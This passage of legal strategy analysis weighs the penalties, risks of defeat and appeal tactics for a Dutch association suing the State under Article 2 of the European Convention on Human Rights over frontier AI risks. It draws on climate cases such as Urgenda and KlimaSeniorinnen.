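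The association could ask for a financial penalty too. In January 2025 the District Court of The Hague ordered the Dutch state to protect vulnerable nature from nitrogen pollution and attached a €10 million penalty to the order. That is a small sum for a state, but a minister who had to pay it would have to explain the payment to parliament.

### The risks of losing

A defeat could leave the association with legal fees and, more seriously, make later cases harder to win. If a court held that the danger from frontier AI was too speculative to trigger Article 2, the State would quote the ruling against later claimants, including those with better evidence. Ministers might also cite it as a reason to do nothing, although the absence of a legal duty would not show that the technology is safe.

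Unsuccessful suits sometimes produce useful law. Norway won *Greenpeace Nordic*, but the judges announced a duty to assess that is among the best authorities for the third draft order. The Portuguese children's case made later suits harder, because its ruling on jurisdiction makes it very difficult to sue a foreign state in Strasbourg over climate change, and probably over AI. Kaminski (2026), in *On the road with the KlimaSeniorinnen*, reports that the Court has struck out nearly all the other climate cases that were waiting behind these first ones.

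The association can limit the damage by bringing a narrow case first. It could ask only for an assessment of biological and cyber attacks and leave loss of control for later. If it lost, the judges would not have decided whether the State must prevent a loss of control, so a later claimant could still raise that question with stronger evidence.

The association should also think carefully before taking a defeat to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Suppose the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the claim for lack of evidence but confirmed its broad reading of "immediate" in *Urgenda*. The Strasbourg court might reject that reading, and people with climate claims in the Netherlands could then no longer rely on it. In that case the association would do better to accept the defeat, collect evidence and sue again in The Hague.
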